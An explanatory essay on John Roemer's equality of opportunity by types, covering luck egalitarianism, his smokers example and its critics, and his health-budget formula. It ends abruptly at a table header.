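# John Roemer's equal opportunity by types: comparing people with others in the same circumstances instead of separating effort from luck

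## The difficulty of separating effort from luck

Equality of opportunity by types is a method for choosing public policies so that people's results in life depend on how hard they try and as little as possible on the circumstances they started in. The economist John Roemer proposed it in 1993. A planner using the method sorts people into groups with the same background, judges each person's effort only against that of others in their group, and looks for the policy that brings the groups' results closest together. Economists have used the method to calculate school budgets and income taxes, and computer scientists have used it to define fairness in automated decisions.

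The background to the method is a dispute in political philosophy about luck. Many egalitarians think that an inequality is unjust when it comes from luck and acceptable when it comes from choices for which people are responsible. Philosophers call this view luck egalitarianism, though *Justice and Bad Luck*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that not everyone given the label likes it. Much of the inspiration came from John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) compared birth to a social lottery that assigns families and class positions and a natural lottery that assigns biological potential. Nobody deserves what they draw in either. But people also choose what to do with what they draw, and it seems wrong to make careful people bear the consequences of others' recklessness. Luck egalitarians want to respect both ideas, which they can do only if someone can tell where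 luck stops and effort begins.

### From preferences to choice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew one such line in his two-part 1981 article "What Is Equality?". He separated a person's tastes and ambitions from their resources, among which he counted mental and physical powers. He argued that society should make up for poor resources but leave people to bear the cost of their own preferences. A 2000 review of *Liberalism, justice, and markets* gives Dworkin's shorthand for this view: a just distribution is "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". Someone may end up richer than a neighbour by saving instead of spending, but not because of a rare inborn talent. Dworkin's best-known character is Louis, who trains himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs before he can be as content as other people. Dworkin thought society should not buy Louis his claret, as it would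 have to if it aimed at equal contentment.

Dworkin also distinguished option luck, which is how a deliberate gamble turns out, from brute luck, which does not result from a gamble the person chose to take. Roemer's 1995 essay in the Boston Review illustrates the difference with a truck. If it runs a red light and hits you on the pedestrian crossing, you have bad brute luck, but if it hits you while you are jaywalking, you have bad option luck because you chose to take a risk. A person who goes blind from a genetic condition has bad brute luck, but if they had earlier turned down suitable insurance, their later poverty is partly the result of a gamble. A choice between similar risks may also give a person little control over the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a farmer whose only options are a 75 per cent risk of losing the crop to cold and a 70 per cent risk of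 losing it to flooding. Whichever the farmer picks, a ruined harvest is mostly brute luck.

In 1989, two philosophers who shared Dworkin's aims criticized his distinction between preferences and resources. Richard Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, objected that people are at most partly responsible for their preferences, because biology and upbringing help form them. He thought it would be absurd to blame a man who cannot use his legs for not developing a full set of aims that don't require them. Arneson also rejected equal welfare as a goal, because two people with the same tastes and resources may gamble for high stakes, and the loser then has no claim on anyone. He proposed equal *opportunity* for welfare instead. In his account, each person starts adulthood facing a decision tree whose branches are the lives open to them. Opportunities are equal when expected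 welfare is the same for everyone on their most prudent path, the same for everyone on their second most prudent path, and so on. If some people are worse at finding or following good paths through no fault of their own, their options must be better by enough to make up for it.

G. A. Cohen (1989) made a similar argument with a different example in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*. Paul loves photography, which is expensive, and Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul cannot help hating fishing. On Dworkin's view, Paul has no complaint, since he could afford to fish as easily as Fred does. Cohen argued that egalitarians should subsidize Paul's camera, because his expensive taste is bad luck, just as a weak back would be. Louis still gets nothing, but now because he chose to acquire his taste. Someone who recklessly let their powers decay would also get nothing, even though powers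 are resources. Cohen thought egalitarians should distinguish disadvantages due to bad luck from those people are responsible for, whether the disadvantages come from preferences or resources.

Cohen and Arneson disagreed about what to equalize. Cohen pointed out that egalitarians would give a paralysed man a wheelchair however cheerful he was, which suggests that welfare is not all that matters. They would also pay for medicine for a man who can move his arms well but suffers severe pain afterwards, which suggests that resources are not all that matters either. Cohen therefore spoke of equal access to "advantage", which covers both. But he and Arneson held similar views on responsibility, and those views are hard to apply. An official can often tell a taste from a disability, but to find out whether Paul could have helped hating fishing, the official would need to know a good deal about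 Paul's past, and perhaps something about free will.

### How effort and luck run together

The separation problem is the difficulty of dividing a person's results into a part due to effort and a part due to luck when luck also shapes effort. It has causal, metaphysical and practical forms, and writers do not always distinguish them.

The causal problem is that luck encourages effort and effort brings more luck. Rawls, quoted in Arneson's *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, wrote that even a person's willingness to try is "dependent upon happy family and social circumstances". *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) gives the example of a child who grows up in a circus family. Having that family is brute luck, and it gives the child a chance to learn acrobatics. The child is also talented and practises hard. Seeing this, the family puts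 more into the child's training, which is further good luck, and the child practises even harder. The child's eventual skill comes from both the circus upbringing and hard work, and there is no sensible way to say how much comes from each, just as one cannot say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

Arif Khan and colleagues doubt that the circus child's head start in acrobatics need be unfair, since it does not bring an advantage in every other field. They worry more about what they call the snowball effect. A candidate who wins a job gets training and experience, and so enters the next competition stronger. An applicant with bad credit gets a loan at a ruinous interest rate, defaults, and has worse credit the next time. If an investment bank gives women smaller portfolios than men, the women will later have thinner records, and promotions based only on records will favour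 the men. After a few rounds, the difference in qualifications appears to explain everything, and the original discrimination is no longer visible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same difficulty with a numerical example in which talent is pure luck, effort is not, and four people have 80 units of reward to share.

| Person | Talent | Effort | Effort if talent were high | Effort if talent were low | Actual reward | Reward by effort alone |
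|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Low | Low | High | Low | 10 | 17.5 |
| Beatrice | High | High | High | Low | 30 | 22.5 |
| Claude | Low | High | High | High | 20 | 22.5 |
| Dorothy | High | Low | Low | Low | 20 | 17.5 |

If effort did not depend on talent, the last column would remove the influence of luck, because people who try equally hard get the same and people who try harder get more. Paying 15 and 25 would also do this, so the test does not settle how much extra effort ought to earn. But Adam's effort does depend on his talent. If he had been as gifted as Beatrice, he would have worked as hard as she does, and if she had been as ungifted as Adam, she would have slacked as he does. Adam can fairly say that only luck separates him from Beatrice. Suppose the planner accepts this and pays people for the average of what they did and what they would have done with the opposite talent.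 Claude then gets the most, Adam and Beatrice tie in the middle, and Dorothy gets the least. Beatrice can now object that she worked as hard as Claude but got less because of how she would have behaved with less talent.

Separating choice from luck is also difficult, because the ability to choose well is partly a talent people are lucky to have. Arneson describes two people who both see the prudent course, but following it takes heroic willpower, which only one of them happens to have. The other gives in. A rule that compensates people for unlucky talents but never for bad choices then implies both that this person should be helped and that they should not.

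The metaphysical form of the problem would remain even if effort and luck never affected each other in this way. Every effort has causes, those causes have causes, and the chain runs back to a time before the person existed. According to what philosophers call the regression principle, if the causes of something are a matter of luck for you, so is the thing itself. Anyone who accepts this principle, and also thinks that responsibility requires choice or control, has to conclude that nobody is responsible for anything. All inequality is then bad luck for those at the bottom, and luck egalitarianism becomes equality of results. Arneson accepted that his own theory, equal opportunity for welfare, is equivalent to equal welfare if hard determinism is true, that is, if every act has prior causes and this rules out responsibility.

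Some philosophers think this conclusion is so absurd that it refutes the principle. Thomas Nagel answered that the principle is more than a hasty generalization, because people also find it convincing in new cases. For instance, many people hesitate to blame an adult whose crimes grew out of a deprived childhood. Other philosophers hold that people are responsible for what they do after normal deliberation, whatever caused the deliberation. This view preserves responsibility but may not justify much inequality, since some people have far better options to choose from than others.

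Cohen accepted that political philosophers may be stuck in the free will problem, but he called this "just tough luck" and no reason to abandon the argument. He also argued, less bluntly, that choices are more or less genuine, so nobody needs a sharp boundary. For example, the more a person knew when choosing, the less they have to complain about. *The Metaphysical Case for Luck Egalitarianism* quotes Saul Smilansky's remark that a hard determinist would regard Cohen's idea of genuine choice as simply mistaken. The remark seems fair, because a scale of genuineness is useful to someone who already believes that some choices are genuine but gives a determinist no reason to believe it.

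Even if philosophers settled these questions, there would still be a practical problem, because no one can directly observe how hard a person has tried. Arneson admitted that real agencies would be "staggeringly ignorant" of the facts his theory requires, because some of the information is impossible to gather and some of it citizens would not trust a government to hold. In a 1995 postscript, he added that it is hard to distinguish the prudence people are born with from the prudence they have earned by working on their own characters.

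Rawls had made much the same point about effort. He wrote that better-endowed people are more likely to strive, and that there seems to be "no way to discount for their greater good fortune". Robert Nozick, a libertarian critic, took Rawls to be denying that people control their efforts at all. Cohen thought this was a misreading, and Arneson likewise takes Rawls to mean that some striving deserves credit but nobody can tell how much. Cohen did not think this uncertainty justified Rawls in giving effort no reward. If the right rate lies between 0 and 100 per cent and nobody knows where, it does not follow that the rate should be 0.

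Solving one form of the problem may not help with the others. A complete record of everyone's life would give the official the missing information, but it would not resolve the case of Adam and Beatrice. Proof that people have free will would do little to help a tax office separate effort from luck.

### Roemer's proposal

Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, called Dworkin's work path-breaking but asked why people who are not responsible for their family background should answer for preferences that the same background gave them. In his own proposal, the *objective* is the good for which society wants to equalize opportunities, such as income, life expectancy or earning power. *Circumstances* are features of a person or their surroundings for which society decides not to hold them responsible, such as race, sex, disability or parents' education. A *type* is the group of people who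 share the same listed circumstances. *Effort* is the behaviour for which society does hold people responsible, and in Roemer's calculations it is whatever still makes results differ among people of the same type under the same policy. *Policy* is the instrument, such as a budget or a tax, that a planner (the public body that Roemer imagines making the decision) uses to influence results. People who hold the same rank for effort within their own types count as having tried equally hard. The planner chooses the policy that comes closest to giving them equal results, as measured by a formula based on the worst-off type.

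Roemer uses types to address the causal form of the problem. If steelworkers' children as a group study less than professors' children, he attributes the difference to the group and holds no child responsible for it. Nobody needs to divide the young acrobat's skill into shares, because the planner compares the acrobat with other circus children. The list of circumstances addresses the metaphysical form. Roemer asks society to decide what it will hold people responsible for, instead of trying to discover what they are ultimately responsible for, and different societies may decide differently. He addresses the practical form by defining effort as what is left over after circumstances and policy are accounted for. As long as more effort always brings a better result, the planner can infer a person's effort rank from their rank within their type for income, or for whatever the objective is, without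 observing effort. The objective and the policy do not help solve the separation problem. They specify what the planner is trying to equalize and by what means, and they are compatible with Cohen's answer, Arneson's or neither.

Arif Khan and colleagues praise Roemer for bypassing the idea that anyone can split a person's qualifications into effort and circumstance. Roemer himself, however, presented his procedure in the Boston Review essay as a way to sort the consequences of behaviour into those due to choice and those due to circumstance. If the procedure is meant to do this sorting, a planner needs a complete list of circumstances, since any that are missing will be mistaken for effort, whereas a planner who bypasses the question needs only a list that people can accept as fair.

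## Two smokers: judging effort by rank among people in the same circumstances

In 1995, two years after publishing "A pragmatic theory of responsibility for the egalitarian planner", Roemer explained his method to general readers in the Boston Review with an example about who should pay for lung cancer. He compared two sixty-year-old smokers, a black male steelworker and a white female college professor, who had both heard plenty of warnings about cigarettes. A society that wanted equal opportunities for health would leave smokers to pay for the resulting diseases if smoking were purely a matter of choice, and would pay for everyone if it were purely a matter of background. Roemer thinks that both play a part, and he wants to divide the cost without analyzing each smoker's motives.

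### From years smoked to percentiles

For this example, Roemer supposes that society lists age, ethnicity, gender and occupation as circumstances. All sixty-year-old white female professors then belong to one type and all sixty-year-old black male steelworkers to another. Occupation is on the list even though Roemer concedes that people partly choose their economic class and education. He counts these as circumstances here because he assumes that nobody choosing them thinks about whether they will end up smoking.

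In Roemer's invented figures, the median professor has smoked for 8 years and the median steelworker for 30. He thinks these two people have acted equally responsibly. If society decides to pay all the median professor's medical costs when she gets lung cancer, it should pay all the median steelworker's costs too. Likewise, a professor who has smoked for longer than 80 per cent of professors should get help to the same extent as a steelworker who has smoked for longer than 80 per cent of steelworkers, and both should get less help than people of their own type who smoked for less time.

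This way of comparing people can judge two people differently even when they have done exactly the same thing. Suppose a professor and a steelworker have each smoked for 20 years. Their lungs may be in a similar state, but the professor has smoked for longer than most professors, and the steelworker for less time than most steelworkers. By Roemer's measure, the steelworker has behaved more responsibly and has the stronger claim on public money.

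Society can help two people to the same extent while spending different amounts on them. It would spend far more on steelworkers as a group than on professors, because thirty years of smoking causes much more cancer than eight. Roemer adds in a footnote that the planner may also have to allow for the part of the income gap between a steelworker and a professor that choice does not explain. No policy can treat the types equally at every percentile, so the planner needs some compromise between percentiles. Roemer left that compromise out of the essay.

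### The argument for rank

Roemer compares percentiles instead of years because the spread of smoking within a type is a fact about the type. A steelworker is more likely than a professor to have smoked for thirty years, and no individual steelworker caused that difference. People are not responsible for their type, so they are not responsible for its spread of behaviour either. Everyone in a type shares all the circumstances that society is willing to excuse, so by society's own standards a person's position within the spread must be due to choice. Roemer concludes that two people at the same position in different types have shown similar willpower.

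He also uses the spread of smoking years within a type to judge what opportunities its members had. If every sixty-year-old steelworker had smoked for 30 years, he would say that steelworkers had no real opportunity to do otherwise, even though nothing physically stopped them. He calls smoking for 8 years as a professor and for 30 years as a steelworker "equally accessible acts" because exactly half of each type smoked less.

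Roemer later gave a numerical version in which effort is measured on a single scale. The members of an advantaged type are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those of a disadvantaged type between 0.25 and 1.25.

| Percentile within type | Effort in the advantaged type | Effort in the disadvantaged type |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 25th | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 50th | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 75th | 1.75 | 1.00 |
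| Top | 2.00 | 1.25 |

An effort of 1.25 puts someone at the 25th percentile of the advantaged type but at the top of the disadvantaged type. Roemer says that the disadvantaged person tried very hard and the advantaged person did not. On his measure, the advantaged person tried only as hard as a disadvantaged person whose effort was 0.5. He argues that effort within a type comes from its members' beliefs and preferences, and that circumstances largely shape both.

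That argument gives the planner a reason to adjust for the type's distribution, but the planner could also do this by measuring how far each person is above or below their type's average. With Roemer's numbers, this would give the same matches as percentiles because the two types' ranges are equally wide. The two methods would differ if the disadvantaged type were spread only between 0.25 and 0.75. The person at the top of that type would be 0.25 above its average, which would match them with someone at the 75th percentile of the advantaged type, whereas Roemer would match them with the person at the top. His choice makes sense if people are no more responsible for how closely bunched their peers are than for how hard their peers work on average. But when nearly everyone in a type behaves alike, a tiny difference in behaviour can produce a large difference in rank.

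Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, attached two conditions to the comparison. The first is that types must be large. He imagines a planner who records race, sex and rural or urban upbringing as two-way divisions, and family income and IQ at four levels each. That makes 128 types, and in a population of about a million the average type has roughly 8,000 members, enough for its distribution to reflect its circumstances rather than chance events in a few members' lives. The second is that a causal theory must explain how circumstances affect effort. Jack belongs to a type of white men from advantaged backgrounds and Jill to a type of black women from disadvantaged ones, and each earns more than 60 per cent of the people in their type. Roemer says that they have tried equally hard, even though Jack may have studied for many more hours, but only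 if social science can explain why Jill's circumstances made studying harder. For the smokers, the planner therefore needs evidence that something about being a steelworker makes it harder not to smoke, as well as evidence that steelworkers smoke more than professors.

### Who decides what counts as a circumstance

The ranking depends on the list of circumstances. Roemer called his theory pragmatic because the planner has no moral theory of responsibility and takes the list from the theory their society holds. In the Boston Review, he expected an individualistic country such as the United States to list fewer circumstances than a social-democratic one such as Sweden. He described the proposal as political, not metaphysical. A planner who believed that nobody has free will could still carry it out.

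Society may also change its mind about which circumstances count. Shortly before the essay appeared, the public had learned that cigarette manufacturers had known for years that nicotine was addictive and that many of them added more of it to their tobacco. Roemer wrote that if doctors could measure a person's biological tendency to addiction, it should count as a circumstance. Some steelworkers who had seemed weak-willed would then belong to a type made up of people who become addicted easily, and smoking for thirty years might be quite restrained compared with others of that type.

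Roemer is a compatibilist about free will, though the planner need not be. He thinks people can be responsible for their actions even if every action corresponds to a state of the brain. He generally holds people responsible for what they seem to have decided calmly and consciously, while accepting that science may one day trace those decisions to circumstances. When a co-author wanted to treat brain scans as circumstances in a study of several countries, Roemer objected strongly, because every action has a corresponding brain state, whether or not the person is responsible, so finding that state does not excuse anyone. He would let the scans count only if someone had a causal theory of how the action came about. The people arguing over the list of circumstances here are researchers, and the same paper includes the choice of circumstances among the decisions that "a social scientist must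 make". In practice, the calculation uses a researcher's guess about society's view.

Roemer's procedure works with any list of circumstances but gives no reason to prefer one, so letting society choose the list leaves society with the problem of separating effort from luck. The results depend heavily on that choice. If society listed nothing, everyone would belong to a single type. The median steelworker would be ranked against professors, and his thirty years of smoking would count entirely against him. If society listed everything that has ever influenced anyone, each person would be the only member of their type, nobody would have a meaningful rank, and the planner would aim for equal results. One reply to the philosopher Christine Sypnowich in a 2023 Boston Review forum came close to this position, arguing that genuinely equal opportunity requires a great deal of equality of outcome.

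A society can therefore follow the procedure correctly and still treat people unjustly. *Justice and the Grey Box of Responsibility* makes the general point that an act may meet all of society's conditions for responsibility even though those conditions are insufficient. Before anyone knew about nicotine addiction, a planner using Roemer's method would have held badly addicted smokers responsible for a lack of willpower. *The Metaphysical Case for Luck Egalitarianism* suggests that a committee of specialists could make an educated guess about the metaphysics of responsibility. An addicted smoker could bring evidence to such a committee, but its members would have to address the question Roemer wanted the planner to avoid. In *Effort as Responsibility*, Jenkins draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young to add that in an unjust society, injustice also affects the deliberation about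 types. The people who would gain most from a long list of circumstances may therefore have little say in writing it.

Roemer himself does not always defer to society. He argues that children below some age of consent, perhaps 16, are not responsible for anything they do, so a person's whole biography up to that age should count as a circumstance. A steelworker who took up cigarettes at 14 would then not be held responsible for having started. A society might well hold teenagers partly responsible, and a strictly pragmatic planner would have to accept that. Roemer presents his view as the right one and says adopting it would have "quite radical implications" for redistribution among adults.

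Still, citizens who will never agree about free will may agree that nobody should get worse medical care because of their parents' schooling, and that is enough for a planner to start work. This approach is much less help to someone who thinks society's list of circumstances is wrong. If society decides that steelworkers have only themselves to blame for smoking, Roemer can object as a fellow citizen, but he cannot say the planner has made a mistake.

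### The exchange in the Boston Review

The Boston Review published Roemer's essay with nine responses and a final reply from him. The respondents were the philosophers T. M. Scanlon, Samuel Scheffler, Arthur Ripstein and S. L. Hurley, the economists Robert Solow and Eric Maskin, the legal scholar Richard Epstein, the historian Elizabeth Fox-Genovese and the political theorist Nancy Rosenblum. Roemer had also tried to answer some likely critics in the essay itself.

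Dworkin held people responsible for preferences they identify with, wherever the preferences came from. Roemer describes a boy who grows up poor, with no books at home and parents who left school early. The boy comes to place little value on education and sees this attitude as part of who he is. Roemer thinks Dworkin would have to say that society owes the boy nothing for the low income that follows. On Roemer's own view, the boy has a claim if society counts something like his parents' education as beyond his control, whatever the boy himself thinks. If the boy's fellow citizens agreed with Dworkin, a planner who followed their views would also give him nothing.

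Another objection was that heavy redistribution would discourage skilled people from working and so reduce national income. Roemer replied that he wanted opportunities to be equal at the highest possible level, which rules out a policy that makes everyone equally poor. He accepted that average income might still fall, and said that anyone who wants to maximize average income cannot also advocate equal opportunity. He gave a similar answer to libertarians, who may grant that children do not choose their families but deny that society must therefore compensate them. Roemer thought this position might be coherent, but that people who hold it have rejected equality of opportunity. These replies are fair as far as they go, but they describe what would be lost under equal opportunity and who would object to it without giving an independent reason to want it, as Roemer acknowledged at the end of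 the essay.

Scheffler later developed a broader criticism of luck egalitarianism. Jenkins quotes him as writing in 2003 that equality is "a moral ideal governing the relations in which people stand to one another", and that its aim is not to compensate people for misfortune. Jenkins thinks Roemer can partly meet this criticism, because Roemer proposes in his work on education to spend money on disadvantaged children before they reach the job market. That defence is harder to apply to the smokers, because society pays the steelworker's hospital bill after he has become ill, and nothing in the example changes the conditions that led so many steelworkers to smoke.

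### Does equal rank mean equal responsibility?

Mathias Risse used Roemer's own argument for rank against it. According to Jenkins, Risse (2002) objected in *What Equality of Opportunity Could Not Be* that people do not control how the other members of their type behave, yet their rank depends on that behavior. Suppose that a third of the steelworkers who smoked for longer than the median steelworker had instead quit before he did. He would now be among the third of steelworkers who had smoked longest, without having smoked a day more, and under Roemer's rule he would get less help with his medical bills.

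Roemer answered in 2003, in a passage that Jenkins quotes. He conceded that, from any one person's point of view, what others do is morally arbitrary, including what others of the same type do if the type is large. But he insisted that "my own effort level is not morally arbitrary for me". One man's smoking hardly changes the distribution for thousands of steelworkers, and he can change his place in it by smoking more or less. Jenkins thinks this reply succeeds, at least until one considers how differently people experience injustice.

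Roemer's reply does show that people have some control over their rank. But whether it is fair for the median steelworker to lose his place when others quit depends on why they quit. If the mill had opened a free clinic for smokers, quitting would have become easier for him too, and his failure to quit would reveal more about him than before. If the other men were just more determined, his own situation would not have changed, and he would drop in rank only because of their strength of character. His peers' behaviour matters as evidence of how hard it was for him to stop, and that evidence is better in some cases than in others. Roemer's reply is also limited because any one steelworker can improve his rank, but they cannot all do so. If they all resolved to halve their years of smoking and succeeded, every man would keep the rank he had. The planner would attribute the improvement to the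 type's circumstances and give nobody credit for it.

Hurley pressed Roemer for longer than any other respondent, first in her 1995 reply, "Troubles with Responsibility", then in an article, *Roemer on Responsibility and Equality* (2002), and a book. Metapsychology's review of the book, *Justice, Luck, and Knowledge*, describes its second half as a sustained argument against Cohen and Roemer. Jenkins quotes her point that rewarding people for making more effort "is not to give them what they are responsible for". In ordinary life, how much effort people make can easily differ from what they are responsible for. A gifted student who writes a fine essay in an hour is responsible for a good essay despite making little effort, while a classmate who toils over a poor one is responsible for a poor essay despite making a great deal of effort. Roemer could reply that he uses "effort" to mean whatever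 society holds people responsible for, which would rule out any such difference. But then he cannot also rely on the everyday thought that people who try harder deserve more, which is a large part of what makes the smokers' case persuasive.

Hurley connects responsibility with whether a person responds to reasons. On that view, a steelworker's responsibility for smoking depends on whether he would have stopped if he had been given a good enough reason, and his percentile does not settle this. People can be ranked by any behaviour that varies among them, even if none of them can control it. Two smokers at the medians of their types might therefore be equally responsible, or neither might be responsible at all. It is also possible for everyone in a group to do something they could have avoided. For example, everyone on a wealthy street may drive to a shop that is five minutes' walk away. By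 the reasoning Roemer applies to his extreme case of the steelworkers, walking would not be accessible to them. His later demand for a causal theory deals with this example, because nothing about living on the street makes walking hard, but he is then using the causal theory to judge what is accessible, which he had originally judged from the distribution.

Jenkins also reports a more radical question from Hurley about what a person would have chosen without luck. If luck has shaped most of someone's life, there may be no answer. Jenkins thinks Roemer does not need one. Roemer compares how people respond to circumstances they actually share, and makes no claim about what a steelworker would do if he had been born a professor's son.

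The working paper *Roemer on Equality of Opportunity* (2001) identifies a problem that arises when responsible choices are correlated with circumstances. Suppose that society considers caution a matter of choice, and that cautious people tend both to avoid cigarettes and to become professors. Professors then smoke less partly because they have chosen to be cautious. But the planner ranks professors only against each other, so a cautious professor looks average, while an equally cautious steelworker stands out among his colleagues and gets credit for his caution. The problem remains even if nobody thinks about smoking when choosing a career, since cautious people could become professors for other reasons. Roemer has a better answer for circumstances that people are born with. If one race or sex is on average more cautious than another, he can say that no individual chose to belong to it and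 that the difference must come from how society treats or raises its members.

### Sociable and solitary smokers

Jenkins accepts more of Roemer's framework than Risse or Hurley does, but he objects to how it compares people within a type. His version of the example counts cigarettes instead of years. One steelworker likes company. His friends each smoke a pack in an evening, and he holds back and smokes only a couple of cigarettes. Another steelworker prefers to go home alone after work, where nobody offers him a cigarette, so he has no need to hold back. Ranking the two men by cigarettes would give the second at least as much credit for restraint, although he has not exercised any.

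Among the professors, company has the opposite effect. The sociable professor has colleagues who do not smoke, so her liking for company keeps her from smoking. A solitary professor smokes a couple of cigarettes to relieve stress. The sociable professor tries no harder than the solitary one, and might smoke too if she spent her evenings alone. The planner therefore counts as effort something that is partly a taste for company or solitude, combined with the habits of the people nearby.

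Roemer's obvious response would be to add sociability to the list of circumstances. Jenkins grants that this would answer the objection if it could be done, but he doubts that it can. He imagines a professor who enjoyed the company of her progressive, luck-egalitarian colleagues and did not smoke. She then moves to a department of hard-nosed followers of Nozick, keeps to herself and starts smoking. Her taste in company has stayed the same, and it protected her in one job and exposed her in the other. The planner would have to record her preferences, her workplaces and perhaps the order in which she worked in them. If the planner kept adding such details, every type would shrink to a single person. (Chance events within a type cause a similar difficulty when economists try to measure how much inequality is due to effort.)

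Jenkins makes the same point about two students, both near the bottom of their types. One attends an expensive private school and is idle. The other lives in a town with high unemployment and is unusually sensitive to how poor her prospects are, so she sees no reason to work for a mediocre future. Most of her classmates face the same prospects and do better, so by Roemer's measure they try harder. Jenkins would not excuse her altogether, but he thinks the planner is wrong to treat the two students as having failed in the same way. He is also uneasy about listing her sensitivity as a circumstance, because the planner would then be sorting people by how well they cope with injustice.

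Roemer replies to examples like these that philosophers "delight in constructing hypothetical examples" in which a missing circumstance makes someone look lazy, and that this holds social science to an ideal standard it can never meet. Every model leaves things out, he argues, and policymakers want to get matters approximately right. This is a reasonable defence of a policy for a large population. If sociable and solitary people are equally common among steelworkers and professors, a planner comparing the two types can learn a good deal about their opportunities while misjudging many of their members. It is less convincing as a defence of the original example, in which a particular man's percentile helps to decide how much of his cancer treatment he has to pay for, because an opposite error in somebody else's case doesn't correct the error in his.

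## A health budget: the formula for an equal-opportunity policy

Roemer's essay about smokers did not say how a planner should compromise when no policy treats the types equally at every percentile. His answer is a formula, which he illustrates most clearly with an imaginary health ministry that must divide a fixed budget between two diseases. In *Equity in Health Care Delivery*, Roemer (2013) used the example to argue that the ministry should equalize people's opportunities for health. He was arguing against the usual idea of fairness in medicine, that people with similar health needs should get similar treatment.

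### The ministry's problem

The country has two types, the Rich (three quarters of the population) and the Poor. The ministry holds that income should not affect how long anyone lives, so it treats income as a circumstance, regardless of how people became rich or poor. The objective is life expectancy, and effort is lifestyle, such as diet, exercise and smoking. Both types get cancer, but only the Poor get tuberculosis. The ministry has $3,000 per inhabitant and must decide how much to spend on each case of each disease.

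Roemer worked out the figures with the economist Alain Trannoy. They score lifestyles so that the Poor are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the Rich from 0.5 to 1.5. A person with lifestyle q gets cancer with probability 1 − 2q/3, and a Poor person gets tuberculosis with probability 1 − q/3. The Poor person with the worst lifestyle is therefore certain to get both diseases, and the Rich person with the best lifestyle is certain to get neither. Overall, a third of the Rich and two thirds of the Poor get cancer, and five sixths of the Poor get tuberculosis.

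Healthy people live to 70. Without treatment, cancer patients die at 50 and tuberculosis patients at 30. If the ministry spends x dollars on a case, a cancer patient lives to 70 − 20/(x + 1) and a tuberculosis patient to 70 − 40/(0.1x + 1), so more money always extends a patient's life but never restores the full 70 years. Someone with both diseases dies at the earlier of the two ages.

### The formula

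Roemer writes vᵗ(π, φ) for the result for people at rank π of type t under policy φ. The rank π runs from 0 at the bottom of a type to 1 at the top. In the health example, φ is a pair of spending figures, one for each disease. For the Poor, vᵗ(0.5, φ) is the life expectancy of a Poor person with the median Poor lifestyle.

If the ministry cared only about people at the median, it would compare the median Rich person with the median Poor person and choose the budget that made the lower of the two life expectancies as high as possible. (It would not just make them equal, since it could do that by letting both die young.) But the best budget for people at the median may not be the best for people at the 10th percentile, and the country can have only one budget. Roemer's compromise gives every rank the same weight. The equal-opportunity policy is the φ that maximizes

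∫₀¹ minₜ vᵗ(π, φ) dπ

At each rank, "minₜ" takes the lowest result among the types, which need not come from the same type at every rank. The integral averages these lowest results over all the ranks, and the planner chooses the affordable policy with the highest average. On a graph of results against rank, each type has its own curve, and the planner maximizes the area beneath whichever curve is lowest at each rank.

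In 2002 Roemer mentioned two alternatives to this compromise. The planner could find the best policy for each rank and then average the policies, or could maximize the average result of whichever type has the lowest average. He had no strong preference among the three and sometimes chose the one that was easiest to compute.

Under the formula, the health ministry would spend $686 on each case of cancer and $13,027 on each case of tuberculosis. A utilitarian ministry, which maximizes average life expectancy in the whole population, would spend $1,915 on each case of cancer and $10,571 on each case of tuberculosis. The equal-opportunity ministry spends more on tuberculosis because only the Poor get it, so the money reaches them without anyone having to ask who is poor. The Rich still outlive the Poor at every rank, so the lowest result is always that of the Poor, and in this case the formula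 amounts to maximizing their average life expectancy.

A ministry following the maximin rule would care only about the worst-off people in the country, here the Poor with the worst lifestyles. On the same assumptions, it would spend about $654 on a case of cancer and $13,092 on a case of tuberculosis. This budget is slightly further from the utilitarian budget than Roemer's is.

Roemer and Trannoy say the remaining gap between the types is less than a year. By their equations it averages about seven days under the equal-opportunity budget and eleven under the utilitarian one, because a few hundred dollars almost cures cancer in this imaginary country. The example shows which way the formula moves money, but not how much difference it would make in a real health service.

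Average life expectancy is a little lower under the equal-opportunity budget than under the utilitarian one, and critics may call that inefficient. Roemer and Trannoy reply that both budgets are efficient in the economist's usual sense, because under either the ministry could lengthen some people's lives only by shortening others'. Calling only the utilitarian budget efficient assumes that society wants to maximize the average.

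### Doing without a measure of effort

The health ministry has a score for lifestyle, but planners usually have no measure of effort at all. Roemer's formula can still be used if three assumptions hold:

1. A person's rank within their type measures how hard they tried.
2. Once type and policy are fixed, effort is all that makes results differ.
3. More effort brings a better result.

The planner can then infer people's effort ranks from their results. To find vᵗ(0.6, φ) when the objective is income, the planner looks up the income that 60 per cent of type t fall below. This requires knowing, or predicting, how incomes would be distributed within each type under each policy.

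Roemer defends the first assumption with the argument he used for the smokers, that nobody is responsible for how their type as a whole behaves. He treats the third as part of what "effort" means. An economist might object that work is unpleasant, so if the objective is welfare, people who make more effort get less of it. Roemer answers that effort here means industriousness, the trait that leads some people to work more than others, rather than hours of labour, and that industrious people end up better off than lazy ones. He also sets aside useless effort, such as sticking to a diet that does not work. Where effort has several parts, the planner can combine them into an index. *How to equalize opportunities* suggests one for life expectancy made up of smoking, eating and exercise habits.

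Roemer calls the second assumption conservative, in the political sense as well as the statistical one. Since the planner mistakes any unlisted circumstance, such as natural talent, for effort, the resulting policy does less for disadvantaged people than it should. He also admits that the method does not distinguish effort from luck. (How much of the inequality within a type really is effort is a question that economists have studied with Swedish incomes.)

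Luck can mislead a planner who relies on results alone. Suppose two Poor men have the same lifestyle, but only one gets cancer. If the ministry ranked them by their age at death, it would conclude that the man with cancer had tried less hard. Roemer and Trannoy avoid this by using the average life expectancy of everyone of the same type and rank, sick or well. But to calculate that average, the ministry has to collect information about lifestyles, which the three assumptions were supposed to make unnecessary.

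### Four policies

In the health ministry's problem, the Poor have the lowest results at every rank, so some of the differences between possible rules don't appear. An invented example with smaller numbers shows them. It has two types of equal size, and half of each type ranks low in effort and half ranks high. The planner can choose among four policies, and the first four columns of figures give the resulting length of life in years.

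| Policy | Poor, low rank | Poor, high rank | Rich, low rank | Rich, high rank | Average of everyone | Roemer's formula | Lowest result | Lowest type average |
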